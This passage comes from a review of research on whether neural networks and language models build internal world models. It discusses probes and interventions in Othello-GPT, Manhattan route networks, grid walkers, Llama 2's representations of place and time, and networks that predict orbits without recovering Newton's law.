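A linear probe of the new model identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the writer model and 12.5% for a random guess. The new model's activations also arranged the eight directions in a ring, and the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible circular orders. In a control model, trained on text where the program jumped between all eight directions at random, the probe still identified the active direction correctly 52% of the time, but the true order fitted no better than most others. The ring therefore came from the pattern of switches and not from the directions themselves.

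Researchers have less evidence of this kind from models trained on real text, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for finding candidate belief states in large pre-trained models, but presents its findings as preliminary.

### Place and time in Llama 2

When a model is trained on natural text, researchers can look for known facts about the world in its activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes on the activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

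For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places they had not been trained on, and 84% in when historical figures died. They explained only 36% for locations within New York City, many of them obscure. Probes did better on larger models, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

A probe could be accurate even if the model contains no map. The activations might record only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn during its own training where each country lies. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they calculated the percentage of other predicted positions that were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. The average was 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it had not, compared with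 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity followed place or time. In one experiment, they prompted the smallest model with the name of a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19". Setting a single time neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted. This shows that the model uses the neuron for dates in one kind of sentence, which is much less than the Othello interventions showed about how a model uses its representation of the board. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe the representations they found as ingredients of a world model.

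Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that a map of this kind counts as learned. Paris and Lyon appear together in text more often than Paris and Lima, so simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map. Finding such a map in a deep network therefore does not show that the network has done anything sophisticated. It still shows that text carries much information about the world, which must be true for the world-model claim to hold.

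Some later studies examine states that a model has to infer from its input text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for representations of objects' positions in three-dimensional space. Its interventions provide evidence that the model uses a linear representation of those positions to make predictions.

The most detailed evidence from a production model comes from a simpler task, predicting line breaks in fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as Anthropic's "lightweight production model". The model receives tokens, not characters, so to predict a break it has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line and determine whether the next word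 will fit.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the running count of characters as a position along a curve in its activations. Attention heads then transform these curves so that the model can predict accurately, and interventions supported this account. The running count fits the definition of a world model well because it is a changing hidden state that the model computes and uses. But the "world" here is the layout of a page, and the result does not show that the model has similar representations of places, people or events.

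### Which statistics shape the internal geometry

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why maps and calendars appear in so many models. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them, so January and March are related in much the same way as June and August. Karkada and colleagues proved that a simple word-embedding model, which learns only from how often pairs of words occur together, will then represent month number *m* mainly by two coordinates proportional to

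cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12)

One theory predicts that representations of the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, that those of years form a curved line, and that a linear probe can recover the coordinates of places. The predicted shapes match those in large language models.

The circle also remained when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the season, so each month still appeared with a distinctive set of words. This supports the view that the shape reflects a real hidden variable, the time of year, and not only a few sentences that list the months. It also confirms that a map or a circle alone is poor evidence of anything specific to next-token prediction in large networks.

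*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines how the prediction task shapes the geometry. Its walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, it must finish where it started, and every path that does so is equally likely. Small transformers saw up to eight steps at a time and learned to predict the next one.

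The best prediction depends on the walker's position and how many steps remain, not on the order of its earlier moves. After six steps, a walker two squares to the right of the centre moves left with probability 33%, right with 18%, and up or down with about 24% each. If it is in the same place with only two steps left, it must move left.

The researchers trained other networks on walks that could end at either of two points, or that had to avoid obstacles. All three versions used the same grid but had different next-move probabilities. This let the researchers separate two possible influences on the activations, the information needed to predict the whole future (position and time) and the information needed only for the next move.

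The networks represented the walker's position and the time first, and its next-move probabilities later. Just after the first attention step, the activations depended almost entirely on the walker's average horizontal movement per step, its average vertical movement per step and the logarithm of the number of steps taken, which together give its position and the time. At this stage, well-trained networks for different versions scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical geometry. Later layers turned this shared representation into each version's next-move probabilities, and the similarity fell sharply.

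In the first stage, the attention head gives nearly equal weight to every past move. The network represents left and right as opposite directions, and does the same for up and down. Averaging the moves right, right, up and left therefore gives a quarter of a step to the right and a quarter of a step up. Multiplying by four, the number of moves, gives the walker's position, one square right and one square up.

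In the version with obstacles, three squares had identical next-move probabilities but different longer futures. The networks still represented these squares separately, as Shai and colleagues' theory would predict. However, averaging moves produces a full position whether or not the next move depends on it. The networks may therefore carry the extra information because computing it takes a transformer little computation, and not because they needed it to minimize the loss.

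The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted the moves equally well. Probes could recover position and time from these networks too, but the networks mixed them with other information instead of representing them in a separate stage. The prediction task determined what the networks had to track, but their design influenced whether they represented it as a clear map.

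## Whether the internal model is accurate, compact and used

A network that tracks an Othello board or a position on a grid has some kind of internal model. That model fully supports the world-model claim only if it matches the true state in rare situations as well as common ones, is simpler than a long list of special cases, and affects what the network predicts.

### Good directions from a wrong map

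In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contains the start and destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one network on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

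All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for pairs of places that were not in the training data, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

Legal next turns are weak evidence of an accurate map, because many different places allow the same next turn. A small game shows the problem. Players drop discs into two columns, each with room for three, and a sequence such as "1, 2" records the columns they chose. A program that ignores the board and gives each column a 50% probability proposes only legal moves until a column is full. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations, using two tests:

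- **Compression.** The sequences "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave one disc in each column. A network with an accurate model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** After "1, 2" each column holds one disc, while after "1, 1" the first column holds two. Either column is a legal next move in both cases. But two more discs fit in column 1 only after "1, 2", so the network should accept the continuation "1, 1" there and reject it in the other case.

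The program that ignores the board passes the compression test, because it accepts everything, but it fails the distinction test.

In Manhattan, two routes lead to the same state if they reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%:

| Training routes | Top-ranked turn is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction |
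|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The last column compares pairs of places. Of the continuations legal from only one place in a pair, it shows the share that the network also accepted from only that place. The first two scores are hard to interpret because many legal turns never lie on a shortest route, and a network that has seen only shortest routes is right to give those turns a low probability. This problem does not apply to the network trained on random walks. That network told different places apart but often failed to recognise when two routes had reached the same place. It scored 100% when the compression test covered only the next turn.

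The compression test is also strict. The researchers tried 30 continuations for each pair of routes and failed the pair if the network got any of them wrong. A network that handled each continuation correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 55% of pairs. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that the network is wrong about half the streets.

To see what map the networks' routes implied, Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that drew one from 6,400 routes. The program added a nonexistent street only when it could not follow a route without one. The map for the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

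They also tested the networks with forced detours, replacing some of the turns with random legal ones while making sure that the destination was still within reach:

| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, which probably explains much of the first network's collapse. The random-walk network handled most detours well even though its implied map was wrong, so an inaccurate model does not always make a network fragile.

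Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% for compression and 100% for distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the first version still completed 97% of games legally and the second only 5%. The first version, which is the best known, therefore meets the accuracy condition about as well as any network could, but the same design does not meet it when trained on championship games.

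Language models trained on ordinary text did worse. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further statements consistently for only 21% of the arrangements tested. The researchers tried five further statements in each case, and a longer test could have lowered the score but not raised it. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

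### Training for consistency

Changes in training can make a network's internal model more consistent. Zhong and colleagues found that training a network to predict several tokens ahead makes its representations of routes with the same future more similar, but can also teach it connections that do not exist. In their simplest example, one path runs from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. A network trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E.

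Their remedy adds two training penalties, which pull the network's prediction of its own later state towards the state it actually reaches and towards the representation of the correct token. On artificial street networks, the similarity between representations of routes with the same destination and next position was 0.22 with ordinary next-token training, 0.32 with four-token prediction, and 0.38 with four-token prediction plus the penalties. Even the highest figure is far from 1, the value for identical representations. Zhong and colleagues also report that the method made networks trained on Manhattan taxi rides more robust to disturbances.

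### A bag of heuristics

A model can calculate the board accurately without using a compact procedure. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes 2024 work by a group of student researchers on how Othello-GPT calculates the board. They concluded that it probably combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, and called this a "bag of heuristics".

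One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is correct if the move trapped two opposing discs between A4 and the same player's disc on D4. But the neuron's response does not depend on who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules correct it in later layers. Another neuron marks B4 as empty if the token for B4 does not appear before the token for A4.

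The students found similar rules behind the network's choice of moves. In Othello, 1,036 lines of discs can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. Neurons in three of the network's eight layers could identify about three-quarters of these lines almost perfectly. The students could not rule out that the network also contains one short algorithm, but they thought it unlikely.

Mitchell doubts that such a collection of rules is what people usually mean by a world model, because it is neither abstract nor efficient. Mitchell compares the collection to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. Rules tied to particular squares would also be hard to adapt to a 10-by-10 board. Krakauer and colleagues, including Mitchell, cite the students' finding as a reason to doubt that the network's model is compact.

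Others define a world model by what it contains. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. By this definition, Othello-GPT has a world model regardless of how it calculates the board.

We should also expect many local rules because the network has only eight layers. A game can last 60 moves, so the network cannot replay it one move at a time and has to check many parts of the board at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, even though all 1,036 lines follow from the one rule that a move must trap opposing discs. Finding a separate neuron for each line therefore does not show that the collection lacks a short description.

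The two sides are partly judging different things. The board is a compact summary of the game so far, because it replaces up to 60 moves with the contents of 64 squares. The procedure that calculates the board does not seem compact compared with the rules of Othello, though it is far smaller than a table of positions. With three possible contents for each square, there are about 3 × 10³⁰ boards, although many can never occur. Othello-GPT therefore meets the compactness condition for the board it represents, but probably not for the procedure it uses to calculate that board.

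Chawla and colleagues found further evidence that the representation is compact. They trained each network on two games that share a board but have different rules. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps. In another, the player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The networks did not keep a separate internal board for each game. Edits to the internal board in one game worked nearly as well with a probe trained on the other game as with the matching probe.

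A third variant kept the rules but scrambled which token stood for which square. The directions that represented the board in the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The network had apparently learned one structure and used it with both vocabularies. But it had trained on both versions, so this does not show that it could adapt its representation of the board to a game it had never seen.

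### When a network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but the network may not use it. In the Manhattan experiment, linear probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time, yet the networks' routes implied an impossible map.

Interventions directly test whether the language model uses its internal model. The original Othello researchers ran them, and others have since repeated them. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports near-perfect results from simple edits along the directions that linear probes had learned. Chawla and colleagues used similar edits in their variants of the game. Mitchell and several collaborators tried and failed to disprove Nanda and colleagues' claims about linear representations.

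Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless write that there is "only weak evidence" that the internal board is responsible for the network's legal moves. They give no reason, and in the same paragraph they call the representation causally relevant. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that the interventions showed the network using its board.

The best argument for their caution is that an intervention shows what a representation can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Chawla and colleagues, for example, multiplied each edit by five and applied it at all eight layers, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary. Edits that strong could override other calculations that the network usually relies on. A better test of whether the network needs the information about the board would be to remove it and check whether the network still finds legal moves.

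But a crude intervention would be unlikely to change the right moves and leave the others alone, and the original edits did this even for boards that no legal game can reach. So "weak" understates the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to find legal moves. Its ability to use that board for anything else is more doubtful.

### Whether the model carries over to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained networks rely on an internal model of the board by giving them a small amount of data from a new task. A network that relies on such a model should learn the new task in terms of the board. They argue that probes cannot show whether it does, because several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations.

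Researchers gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. They checked whether different sequences of moves that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no pretraining scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer was worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. It was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves, which suggests that it grouped boards partly by their legal next moves.

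Networks sometimes keep such differences. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, transformers represented squares separately even when the squares had identical next-move probabilities.

Random labels are also an unusual test, because a new board's contents don't reveal its label. Earlier training on Othello helped a great deal on more natural tasks. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when Vafa and colleagues asked which player had more discs. The network had learned something about the board that it could use on other tasks, although it did not treat the board as the basis for every new one.

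### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

The same researchers' best-known experiment concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

force ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

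Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the planets' positions at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next ones. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

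In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. From its predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

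That comparison is somewhat unequal. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces separately for each planet so that the masses did not matter. The network still failed.

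A more basic objection is that the network didn't need Newton's law to model the training data. The researchers left out the pull of the planets on one another and generated the orbits from Kepler's equation, so a network that learned to draw ellipses would have an accurate and compact model of the data. A network could therefore fail to find Newton's law and still have a world model, although one with a clear model of positions and distances should have found the forces easier to learn.

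### A reply from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the original experiment represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for any other two intervals. In the trained network, they found that a linear function of the token representations explained only 86% of the variation in position, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly have found a law that depends on them.

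In a simpler experiment with motion along a line, they measured how the quality of this map depended on the number of intervals, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

unexplained variation ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks more tolerant of their own errors, and they then predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens. The researchers also varied how many past positions a network could see, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse:

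| Past positions visible | Variation in force explained | Variation in ellipse measurements explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

When given 100 positions, the network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. It represented the force, as Newton's approach requires, when it was given only two. The same kind of network can therefore learn either model, depending on how many positions it receives.

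The result for two positions is less impressive than it looks. For a short time step Δ*t*,

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/(Δ*t*)²

and acceleration is proportional to force. A network that predicts the next position from the previous two must calculate something very close to the force just to do its task. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a world model should not be equally easy to read from the output, so this is weak evidence that the network discovered a hidden law. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes alone, without interventions.

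The networks given more past positions made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour a model based on ellipses over one based on forces. This seriously weakens the hope that better prediction will lead a network to deeper laws. The model that predicts familiar data best may not carry over to new problems.

### Orbits and frontier models

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without labelling the numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, and the formulas fitted to those predictions did not match Newton's law.

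The training text for these models mentioned Newton's law many times, so lack of exposure does not explain their failure. They may not have recognised that the law applied, or may have made mistakes while filling in hundreds of values. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and much stronger models have appeared since. It does show that a model can have learned a law in words and still not apply it to a list of numbers.
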